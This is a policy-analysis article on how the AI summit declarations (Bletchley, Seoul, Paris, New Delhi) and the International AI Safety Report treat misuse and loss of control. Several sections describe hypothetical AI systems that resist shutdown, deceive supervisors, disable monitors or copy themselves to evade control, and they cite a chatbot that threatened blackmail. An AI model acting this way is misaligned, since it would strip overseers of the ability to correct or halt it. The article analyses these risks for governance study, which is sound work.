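# Loss of control in intergovernmental AI declarations and the International AI Safety Report

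## The summits, the Report and the two kinds of risk

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each produced at least one joint text. At Bletchley, the governments also agreed to back a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and its risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the review throughout. An interim edition came out in May 2024. Two full editions, titled *International AI Safety Report* (the Report), followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

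The governments at Bletchley warned both that people may use AI systems to do deliberate harm and that people may lose control of the systems. Later documents give these two risks very different weight, and the differences are hard to see without consistent terms.

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. In the summit texts, governments often refer instead to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because the most advanced models change over time, a promise about frontier AI covers different models in 2026 than it did in 2023.

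### Misuse, malfunction, misalignment and loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing scam messages. In a malfunction, the system fails to work as its developer or user intended, as when a chatbot invents a tax deadline and presents it as fact. Systemic risks, such as effects on employment, arise from the spread of AI through a whole society. The Report classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary failures of reliability.

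An AI system is misaligned if it tends to act in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The Report's standard example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail and expose him, though nobody had intended it to make threats. Making such a threat falls far short of loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether such episodes are early signs of anything worse.

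Loss of control is a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. In February 2026, the Report still described loss-of-control scenarios as hypothetical. Bengio borrows an illustration from another researcher, in which a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. It needs no malice or consciousness to do this, but it must be capable enough to succeed.

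Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. A misaligned system may be too weak to resist correction, so its operator can switch it off. People can also lose control of a system that never acts against their intentions if they stop supervising it.

### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control is passive when people give up supervision in this way. They hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or they come to trust the systems so much that they no longer try. For example, if a bank's staff approve every lending decision that a system recommends, after some years nobody there may be able to judge an application unaided, and the bank would have to rebuild that skill to return to human decisions. Bengio notes that competition makes this more likely, because a company or government may delegate more than it would like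 in order to keep up with rivals.

Part of the mechanism behind passive loss of control is automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. They also cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. These findings make passive loss of control more plausible, but they concern individuals at single tasks and do not show that a whole society could fail to take back control of its decisions.

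In active loss of control, the system's own behaviour undermines control. It might hide what it is doing from its users, disable the software that monitors it, or copy itself to other machines so that a shutdown has no effect. Most researchers who write about loss of control mean this kind, and so does the International AI Safety Report. Its 2025 edition describes the passive kind and then spends the rest of the chapter on the active kind. The 2026 edition moves the passive kind to a footnote and covers some of it under risks to human autonomy, which it classes as systemic. A government that promises "human oversight" may well mean oversight against either kind.

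### When a person wants the system out of control

A person can set out to put an AI system beyond control, so intention does not reliably separate misuse from loss of control. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) nevertheless distinguishes the two risks this way, referring to "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control".

In a chart in the 2025 edition, Bengio divides loss of control by whether the system actively undermines control, and then divides the active kind by whether somebody designed or instructed it to. Without adequate safeguards, one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a deliberate loss of control, by telling the system to resist all interference and ignore any later request. That person might want to cause harm or to protect the system's operation from outsiders.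 They might also believe, as some AI researchers do, that humanity ought to give way to superior machines. Bengio quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning as saying that "we should not resist succession". Bengio and colleagues add in 2026 that people who have grown attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds.

A system that resists shutdown on its owner's orders doesn't fit well into either category, malfunction or misuse. The 2026 glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, but this system is operating exactly as its user intended. The Report nonetheless discusses the case in its chapter on malfunctions. The case doesn't look much like ordinary misuse either, because a scammer keeps control of the tool and can stop at any time, while someone who has told a system to ignore all further requests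 has given up the means of stopping it.

Some abilities matter to both risks. Bengio's list of capabilities that might let a system undermine control includes persuasion and offensive hacking, which would also be useful to criminals.

A filter that refuses dangerous requests may stop a person who instructs an AI system to resist control, but it offers no protection against a system that does so without instruction. A promise by governments to prevent misuse therefore addresses at most part of the risk of losing control, and possibly a small part. The size of that part is unknown. In 2025 the International AI Safety Report found limited evidence about how many people would want to cause such an outcome, and little research on how to prevent them. How common such motives are was no clearer in the 2026 edition.

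### A declaration and an expert report

Officials negotiate most of a summit declaration before the leaders arrive. The European Union's internal papers record the last week of work on the Paris text, for example. The text reached the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments meet, on 4 February 2025, and a revised version followed after delegations had commented. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Italy attached a statement reserving its position on one initiative. The version ready for adoption, in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX" in place of the number of countries.

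A year later the process was much the same. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated eight days before the New Delhi summit, used the placeholders A, B and C for the endorsing countries. Apart from that list, little except spelling and grammar changed in the final version, which appears in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

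None of these texts is legally binding. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), which concerns the Seoul texts, has the subheading "Approval of a non-binding instrument", and the Paris papers shorten the phrase to "NBI". A government that ignores a declaration it has signed may be embarrassed, but it does not breach a treaty. Some of the texts also cover only civil uses of AI. A footnote to the Paris statement sets this limit "in line with the approach of previous Summits", which means the Bletchley and Seoul texts exclude military systems too. The New Delhi Declaration contains no such limit.

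Governments can press for the removal of sentences they object to, or decline to sign if they object to the whole declaration. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign at Paris. The final text contains wording that every signatory can accept, so it is good evidence of what governments were willing to state together, but not of what any one of them believed. Omissions are especially hard to interpret. A risk may be missing because a single delegation objected or because the host had other priorities, neither of which would mean that the signatories thought the risk was small.

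The Report is produced differently. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the Bletchley summit's chair on its last day, announced that the countries present would support an "international, independent and inclusive" review. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules three months later. Bengio, as Chair, has the final decision on the Report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts. The Chair has to seek consensus among them, and decides alone if there is none. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version, for example with a sentence about loss of control, may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot remove the text.

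Those rules applied to the interim edition and the one that followed. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions state that the independent writers had full discretion over the content. But the British government commissioned the Report, supplies part of its secretariat and holds the copyright, and ministers contribute forewords. The case for the Report's independence rests on the published procedure and the writers' own assurance. This is more than most government-sponsored reviews can offer, but it is not an outside audit.

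The rules also forbid policy recommendations. The Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may impose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. It leaves the choice to governments. The Report must also set out where experts disagree and why. Diplomats have no such duty, and when they disagree they usually soften the wording until the disagreement no longer shows.

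### The sequence of texts

Each edition of the Report came out in time for a summit, the interim edition for Seoul, the 2025 edition for Paris and the 2026 edition for New Delhi. Governments therefore had a recent, though slightly dated, scientific review at each of the last three summits. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and the 2026 edition draws on evidence from before December 2025. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the New Delhi summit as the first of the series in the Global South. The Seoul summit produced two main political texts, one from leaders and one from a larger group of ministers. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both.

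| Date | Text | Who signed or wrote it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | UK government |
| May 2024 | The Report, interim edition | Independent experts under Bengio | Bengio |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | Australian government |
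| January 2025 | The Report, 2025 edition | 96 experts, including nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Bengio |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris statement | 58 countries, without the US and the UK | The Brussels Times |
| February 2026 | The Report, 2026 edition | More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations | Bengio and colleagues |
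| 18–19 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Embassy of India in Belgrade |

### Four questions for each text

Documents with such different origins are easier to compare if the reader checks the same four things in each: whether it names the risk, how certain it makes the risk sound, what it commits anyone to do, and who signed it.

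Governments name a specific risk when they mention misuse, control, or systems that evade oversight. The Seoul and Paris texts both express a general wish for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase that could cover misuse, loss of control, or both. How certain a text is about a risk depends mostly on small differences in wording. Saying that a risk "may arise" is a weaker claim than saying that it exists. In the Report, it also matters whether a passage states the Report's own finding or describes a dispute among experts.

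The strength of a commitment depends on the verb and on who is to act. Ministers who say they will act themselves promise more than ministers who "encourage" companies to act, and ministers who "take note" of an initiative promise nothing. The Report makes no promises, so the question there is how effective it considers existing safeguards.

A declaration's signatories show how far agreement reached. Only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations have the signatures of both leading AI powers, China and the United States. China signed neither of the Seoul texts, and the United States signed at Seoul but not at Paris. The Report has no signatories, and the nearest equivalent is the list of governments that nominated panel members. The United States had a nominee in 2025 but is not on the list in the 2026 edition.

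## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

The UK government chose the summit's subject in advance. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its guide to the meeting, named two risks to concentrate on, misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing international bodies and national governments. It illustrated misuse with biological attacks, cyber-attacks and interference with critical systems. It gave no example of loss of control, referring only to advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their own values. The Declaration, which governments agreed on the summit's first day, names the same two risks and is similarly more specific about misuse.

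### The paragraph on frontier AI

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, begins with the benefits of AI and then turns to risks in everyday fields such as housing, employment and health. There it lists concerns including fairness, privacy and "appropriate human oversight", and affirms "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". Frontier AI comes in the fourth paragraph, which has six sentences.

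In the declaration, the governments state without qualification that "particular safety risks arise" at the frontier of AI. They define the frontier fairly broadly, including both general-purpose models and narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. A specialised program for designing proteins might therefore count.

In the second sentence, the governments write that "substantial" risks "may arise" from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The verb has weakened from "arise" to "may arise" for both risks. Misuse has a plain meaning, but an "issue of control" could be anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can switch off. The reference to alignment also narrows the phrase to systems that act against what people intend, so on a strict reading it excludes passive loss of control, where the system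 may be working as designed. The earlier mention of human oversight comes closer to covering that case, but it was about AI in general.

In the third sentence, the governments explain their concern by stating that these models' capabilities "are not fully understood" and so are hard to predict. In the fourth, they name cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and add that frontier AI may amplify risks such as disinformation.

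In the fifth sentence, which is the strongest, the governments write that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and they trace it to the models' most significant capabilities. The sentence gives accidental and deliberate harm equal weight, but unintentional harm is a broader category than loss of control. For example, an AI system that miscalculated the load on a power grid could do great damage by accident while its operators could still turn it off.

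In the last sentence, the governments say that "deepening our understanding" of the potential risks and of ways to address them is urgent. They had been readier to act on bias and privacy, problems they said it was urgent to address.

### How even the treatment is

Discussions of cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation usually concern misuse, such as a criminal writing malware, a terrorist designing a pathogen, or a foreign agency flooding social media with false stories. Cybersecurity can also bear on control, because an AI system might break into computers without anyone's instruction, but the declaration does not mention this. It gives no example of a control failure, such as a system that deceives its developers or copies itself to escape a shutdown.

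The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release of the same day, repeats the phrase about issues of control but lists only the same three fields as causes of particular concern. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, commented on the text in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, a collection of responses from academics and industry figures. He listed the declaration's areas of concern as disinformation, cybersecurity and biotechnology, and did not mention control.

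The evidence available in 2023 explains part of the imbalance. A week before the summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for participants. As evidence of misuse, *Frontier AI* cited users of hacking forums who claimed to have recreated malware with ChatGPT, and criminals who used AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted. For loss of control, it cited laboratory examples of systems pursuing unintended goals, but no incident, and it described catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Diplomats looking for examples that 28 governments could accept would have found mostly examples of misuse.

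The Declaration leaves open who might misuse AI. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Michael Frank observed that the summit's discussion of cyber threats seemed to cover only non-state attackers, though many American specialists worried more about China. The hosts had made a major effort to include China and could hardly let the discussion become an argument between rivals.

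The declaration was more specific about loss of control than a draft written for the summit by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. The institute's draft, in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023), attributed potentially catastrophic risks to "accidents, misuse, or structural problems", without using the word "control". The institute also wanted a session on "out-of-control AI systems", so the omission does not show that it was indifferent to the risk.

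### What the signatories undertook

The declaration mentions misuse and control together again in a paragraph about companies. The governments say that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". This wording omits the earlier reference to alignment, so it could also cover passive loss of control. But the governments ask only for transparency about plans, and they do not require it. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford, also in the Science Media Centre's collection, read the passage as a sign that governments were staying with voluntary regulation, which he thought very likely to be insufficient. He noted that a recent US executive order on AI already contained binding requirements.

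The governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop policies in proportion to them, though approaches may differ by country. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The governments did not mention misuse or control by name in any of these promises.

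David Meyer, in Fortune (2023), called the declaration a "pretty good snapshot" of what the signatories understood about AI. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed it as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Brakel's draft proposed firmer commitments, including mandatory audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, monitoring of large concentrations of computing power, and a working group to design a new global agency.

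The Declaration had broad support. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it, including China, the United States, India, Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Frank counted nine countries at the summit that belonged to none of the main groups then discussing AI (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). They included China, Indonesia, Kenya and Ukraine. Russia did not take part.

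A more concrete agreement followed on 2 November. According to the UK government, governments and AI companies agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after release. Fewer governments joined it than signed the declaration. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described them as "a western subset" of the signatories.

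### The British government's own wording

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which did not need the agreement of other governments, records that participants considered potential harms from misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". In a later passage on Britain's new AI Safety Institute, the government places loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all". The day before, it had agreed to the phrase "issues of control" in the Declaration. The milder phrase was probably the one that every delegation could accept, though this is an inference from the two texts, and the drafting history might show otherwise.

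The summary is weaker evidence of what governments thought than it first appears, because the word "participants" covers all of the roughly 150 people who attended, including company executives and academics. They also "expressed a range of views" about which risks should come first. They discussed some ideas that went well beyond the Declaration, such as presuming that models are dangerous until their developers prove them safe, setting standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise", and requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

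A week later ministers gave Parliament much the same account. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces a statement by Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy. The statement repeats both of the chair's mentions of loss of control almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm what participants agreed. It adds that they had learned about the risks from demonstrations by a British government taskforce and from the British discussion paper. The agreement that the chair recorded had therefore formed partly around the host's own material.

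The discussion paper gives the fullest account in the British texts of how people might lose control, covering both passive and active loss. It makes an economic argument for passive loss, in which organisations delegate to AI systems that are cheaper or perform better, and taking back control becomes more costly as the economy comes to depend on them. The paper adds that this process may be hard to stop even if many people notice it, and compares it with climate change.

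The International AI Safety Report argues that active loss of control requires a system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from goals that nobody intended.

The paper found only early signs that AI systems had the ability to undermine human control. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and in a later survey they were considerably more likely to agree with the model's opinion. Persuading people on a single topic falls far short of undermining human control. No system at the time could survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet unaided, though some could do parts of the task. The paper concluded that existing capabilities were not sufficient to pose a significant risk.

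Officials openly described the dispute over what might come later. The paper attributes to "many experts" both the view that loss of control is very unlikely and the view that it is a real possibility, without giving numbers for either group. Some researchers doubted that anyone could assess such scenarios, while others regarded them as the default result of current AI development. Officials could set out both positions because nobody had to sign the paper. The UK government (2023) stated on its web page that the paper did not represent government policy.

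### The round tables

Participants also met in eight round tables on the first day. The UK government consulted the chair of each round table and summarised the discussions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which treats misuse and loss of control separately.

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's minister for innovation, chaired the discussion of misuse. His group judged that the latest models, GPT-4 and its equivalents, made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The group considered these risks significant and expected them to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain.

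Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the discussion of loss of control. Her group found the systems of 2023 "relatively easily controlled", because they needed human prompting, generally failed at plans that took time, and could do little in the real world. The group did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight, but it saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems that were misaligned, misused or badly controlled. It also held that people should never delegate some decisions to AI systems, which is a safeguard against passive loss of control.

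Champagne's group, which discussed a risk that already existed in a mild form, asked for better safeguards and for governments, companies and researchers to work together on testing. Oddly, Teo's group discussed a more speculative risk but considered a more drastic remedy, raising the possibility of greater restrictions on frontier development or even a pause in some of it. There is a case for this, since a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to correct the mistake. But it is hard to imagine 28 governments agreeing to a pause in a text that also mentions "pro-innovation" regulation.

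Other groups mentioned control briefly. Scientists in a group led by Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, called for "non-removable off switches". Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI chaired a discussion of national policy, and its summary lists misuse, loss of control and wider social harms together as risks to address. The group led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University used the word "existential" differently, to describe the threat that known AI systems pose to democracy, human rights and equality.

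### The commission for a scientific report

The Declaration does not mention the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, and makes only a general promise to build a shared understanding of the risks. A day later, in the chair's statement, the UK government asked Bengio's team to summarise existing research rather than produce new findings, and to publish before the next summit. The statement describes the scope as "narrowly defined", covering the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The 2026 edition still cites the Declaration to justify its choice of subject.

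Mexico is not listed in the Declaration, but it is listed among the countries that supported the review. This is probably why the UK government later said that 30 nations, including the European Union, backed the review.

### Reactions

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at the University of Cambridge, welcomed the declaration. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he interpreted it as an international consensus that future frontier systems could do catastrophic harm. He took the range of signatories, from Kenya to China, as evidence of more room for agreement than people often suppose. He also warned that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined". This poses a difficulty for the declaration, which explains its control problem in terms of alignment.

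The Declaration's wording was a change of position for at least one government, Australia's. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* recalled that Ed Husic, the minister who represented Australia, had dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article in June 2023. The commenter added that two months later a senior adviser to Husic's department compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Another commenter graded the Declaration's wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, but noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction.

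In *On the UK Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that the Declaration "neglected existential risk". He still thought the frontier paragraph was about as good as such a document was likely to be, and settled for the word "catastrophic". He reported that the campaign group Control AI criticised both the Declaration and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's closing remarks for leaving out extinction. Mowshowitz was also disappointed by the remarks, because Sunak had earlier named existential risk as a priority. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak said before the summit that existential risk was not something people needed to lose sleep over "right now", but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised.

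People who were not negotiating for governments could write more directly. *On the UK Summit* includes a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, among them Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, who warned of a "serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They wanted governments to define red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. Prominent Chinese researchers were evidently willing to use the plainer wording, although their signatures did not commit their government.

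Other critics thought the summit dwelt too much on such dangers. Two days before it opened, more than 100 civil society organisations sent Sunak an open letter, announced in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). They called the event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems", as quoted in EM360Tech's *Why the UK's AI Safety Summit Failed Before it Started*. They objected that the companies building those systems were helping to shape the rules, while the workers and communities most affected had little say. Marcus added his signature in *The UK AI Summit* after the Declaration came out, but the letter was about the summit's agenda and guest list.

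In a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, as Frank reported for CSIS. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, objected in the Science Media Centre's collection that the emphasis on frontier models neglected powerful systems from the previous decade that were already doing harm.

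Two other contributors to that collection read the Declaration in opposite ways. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought it focused on distant risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, when deepfakes and biased outputs were more urgent. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed it as a move away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Both readings are possible because the governments acknowledged a control problem in general terms but gave only familiar dangers as examples.

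Martin thought the important question was how the debate would affect "the balance of finite effort". He compared fears of an AI catastrophe with earlier warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He argued that governments had prepared for a spectacular attack that hardly materialised, and had paid too little attention to the flawed software that made data theft routine. The comparison is a fair warning about attention, but it holds only if catastrophic loss of control is as unlikely as that attack proved to be, which is the point in dispute. Many participants at Bletchley denied that anyone had to choose between addressing immediate harms and existential risk. The four British national academies agreed, and asked for safeguards against both in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*.

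Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, went further and argued that the two concerns have a common cause. He called present harms "a preview of the long-term risks" because both come from systems that don't do what people want. The British discussion paper similarly treats discrimination as a kind of alignment problem. If Armstrong is right, some work on today's faulty systems also reduces the risk of losing control of later ones. It would do less to prevent misuse, where the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

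## The Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration in a video meeting, and 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Of the three texts, only the Ministerial Statement describes how a system might escape human control.

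### What each text names

In the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), leaders at the AI Seoul Summit treat safety as one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. They refer to a "broad range of risks from AI" without naming any. The declaration does not mention misuse or control, and it has no equivalent of the Bletchley sentence about catastrophic harm. The leaders only "note" the companies' commitments.

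In an annex on safety science, the same leaders say they intend to have their public research institutes cooperate on testing, and to use assessments such as the International AI Safety Report to guide policy. They do not say which dangers the institutes should study, and may have left that detail to the ministers, who met the next day.

The companies' text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), is only a little more specific. The companies promise to manage "severe risks" but let each signatory decide what those are. They mention misuse once, as something a risk assessment should consider, and never mention human oversight, misalignment or loss of control. They define frontier AI more narrowly than governments did at Bletchley, counting only general-purpose systems.

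The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gave misuse "by bad actors" as an example of the risks that companies would measure. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, understood the commitments more broadly, saying in a comment published with the release that companies should set thresholds for "meaningful, effective and sufficient human control".

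The ministers name both risks in consecutive paragraphs of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Earlier in the statement, they list "meaningful human oversight" among the principles of AI safety. That principle could cover passive loss of control, but the ministers do not explain it.

### Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4

Paragraph 1.3 is about weapons and paragraph 1.4 is about oversight. The ministers introduce both dangers in nearly the same words, recognising that "such severe risks could be posed" by what a model or system may be able to do, but the rest of the two paragraphs differs.

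| | Paragraph 1.3 | Paragraph 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A system gives meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons | A system evades human oversight |
| Source of the danger | A capability | A capability or a propensity |
| How it might happen | Not described | The system circumvents safeguards, manipulates and deceives people, or copies and adapts itself without permission |
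| Existing law cited | Two weapons conventions, a Security Council resolution and human rights law | None |
| Request for more evidence | None | More empirical data on highly agentic systems |
| Response | Respect existing law and hold multilateral discussions | Prevent misuse and misalignment, partly by working with developers on safeguards |

A "propensity" is something a system tends to do, as distinct from something it is capable of doing. When a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, only the chatbot's capability matters, because the terrorist supplies the intention. A system that evades oversight without instruction must also have a propensity to do so. The International AI Safety Report states that active loss of control requires both capability and propensity, but the ministers wrote "capability or propensity". Under their wording, a system that could deceive its supervisors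 may pose a severe risk even if nobody has seen it try.

The ministers could tie paragraph 1.3 to existing law. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention ban the weapons. The 2004 Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to stop non-state actors from acquiring them, and the ministers' references to "non-state actors" and "means of delivery" echo its language. A government that wants to stop chatbots from teaching people to make or use these weapons can therefore point to duties it already has. No comparable treaty covers a model that copies itself to a server abroad, and the ministers cite no law in paragraph 1.4.

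This legal support is still fairly weak. The ministers only affirm "the continuing importance of acting consistently" with the treaties, which adds no new duty. The treaties bind states, not AI companies, and do not define how much help from a chatbot is too much. They also cover only one kind of misuse. Unlike the governments at Bletchley, the Seoul ministers do not mention cyberattacks or disinformation in their statement. Paragraph 1.3 also does not address governments that might use AI to develop such weapons themselves.

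The ministers treat loss of control as the risk with less settled evidence. They ask for more data only in paragraph 1.4, about systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning systems that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. In the same sentence they acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such systems. They were trying both to gather more evidence and to prevent harm, aims that conflict in the Report's evidence dilemma. They propose a modest but practical step, in which governments would work with developers on safeguards "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight". Paragraph 1.3 contains no technical safeguards.

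These differences could suggest that governments took misuse more seriously than loss of control, because they tied misuse to law and did not ask for more proof of it. But paragraph 1.4 was the most specific description of loss of control that governments had agreed to by then. In it, 27 countries and the EU named three ways a system might escape its supervisors, whereas governments had given no example of a control failure at Bletchley six months earlier. One of the three, copying and adapting without help, closely resembles an ability that the British discussion paper had considered before Bletchley.

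Some journalists gave loss of control as much prominence as weapons, or more. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), an Associated Press report, opened with the danger that AI could "dodge human control" and mentioned weapons later. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* also put evasion of oversight before weapons, and said the statement "lacked specificity". The British government put weapons first in its announcement.

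The two readings are compatible, since one concerns how well governments described the risk and the other concerns what they could do with that description. The legal gap is weak evidence that governments cared less about loss of control than about weapons, because states negotiated the weapons treaties long before general-purpose AI existed and have not had similar time to write rules for systems that evade oversight.

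Paragraph 1.4 still does not describe a full loss of control. A system's escape from control could be temporary, as when it deceives its testers for a week before they discover this and shut it down. The ministers explain how an escape could begin, but not what would happen if nobody could regain control. They also replace Bletchley's "catastrophic" with "severe".

Their reference to copying "without explicit human approval or permission" seems to exclude a system that copies itself on its owner's orders. The next sentence partly covers that case, because preventing "misuse or misalignment" applies to people who deliberately set a system loose as well as to systems that develop unwanted goals.

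### Who signed

Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but China, Brazil and Ireland also signed the Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed at Bletchley, signed it too.

According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts followed the same invitation list as at Bletchley and invited China only to the ministers' meeting, which explains why it is missing from the leaders' Declaration. China is also missing from the Ministerial Statement, although the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says it attended in person and joined that day's discussions on AI safety. The press release gives no reason why China did not sign, and says only that officials looked forward to further engagement.

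The release does not mention Brazil or Ireland. Ireland's absence may matter less than Brazil's because Ireland belongs to the EU, whose representative signed.

Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, an article for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that China's missing signature showed how hard it was to keep the country committed to the summits. But they also pointed out that Presidents Macron and Xi had issued a joint declaration in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, confirming that China would attend the next one.

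The published texts do not support the idea that ministers could describe loss of control so precisely because China was not among them. China may have declined for reasons unrelated to paragraph 1.4.

### The companies' commitments

The original 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them, although a later set of Chinese industry commitments used similar language (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Both sets of commitments included red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm, and openness about what models can and cannot do.

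Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The company would assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development and use, set thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless it reduced them, and explain which safeguards would keep the risks below those thresholds. If no safeguard could do so, the company would not "develop or deploy" the model.

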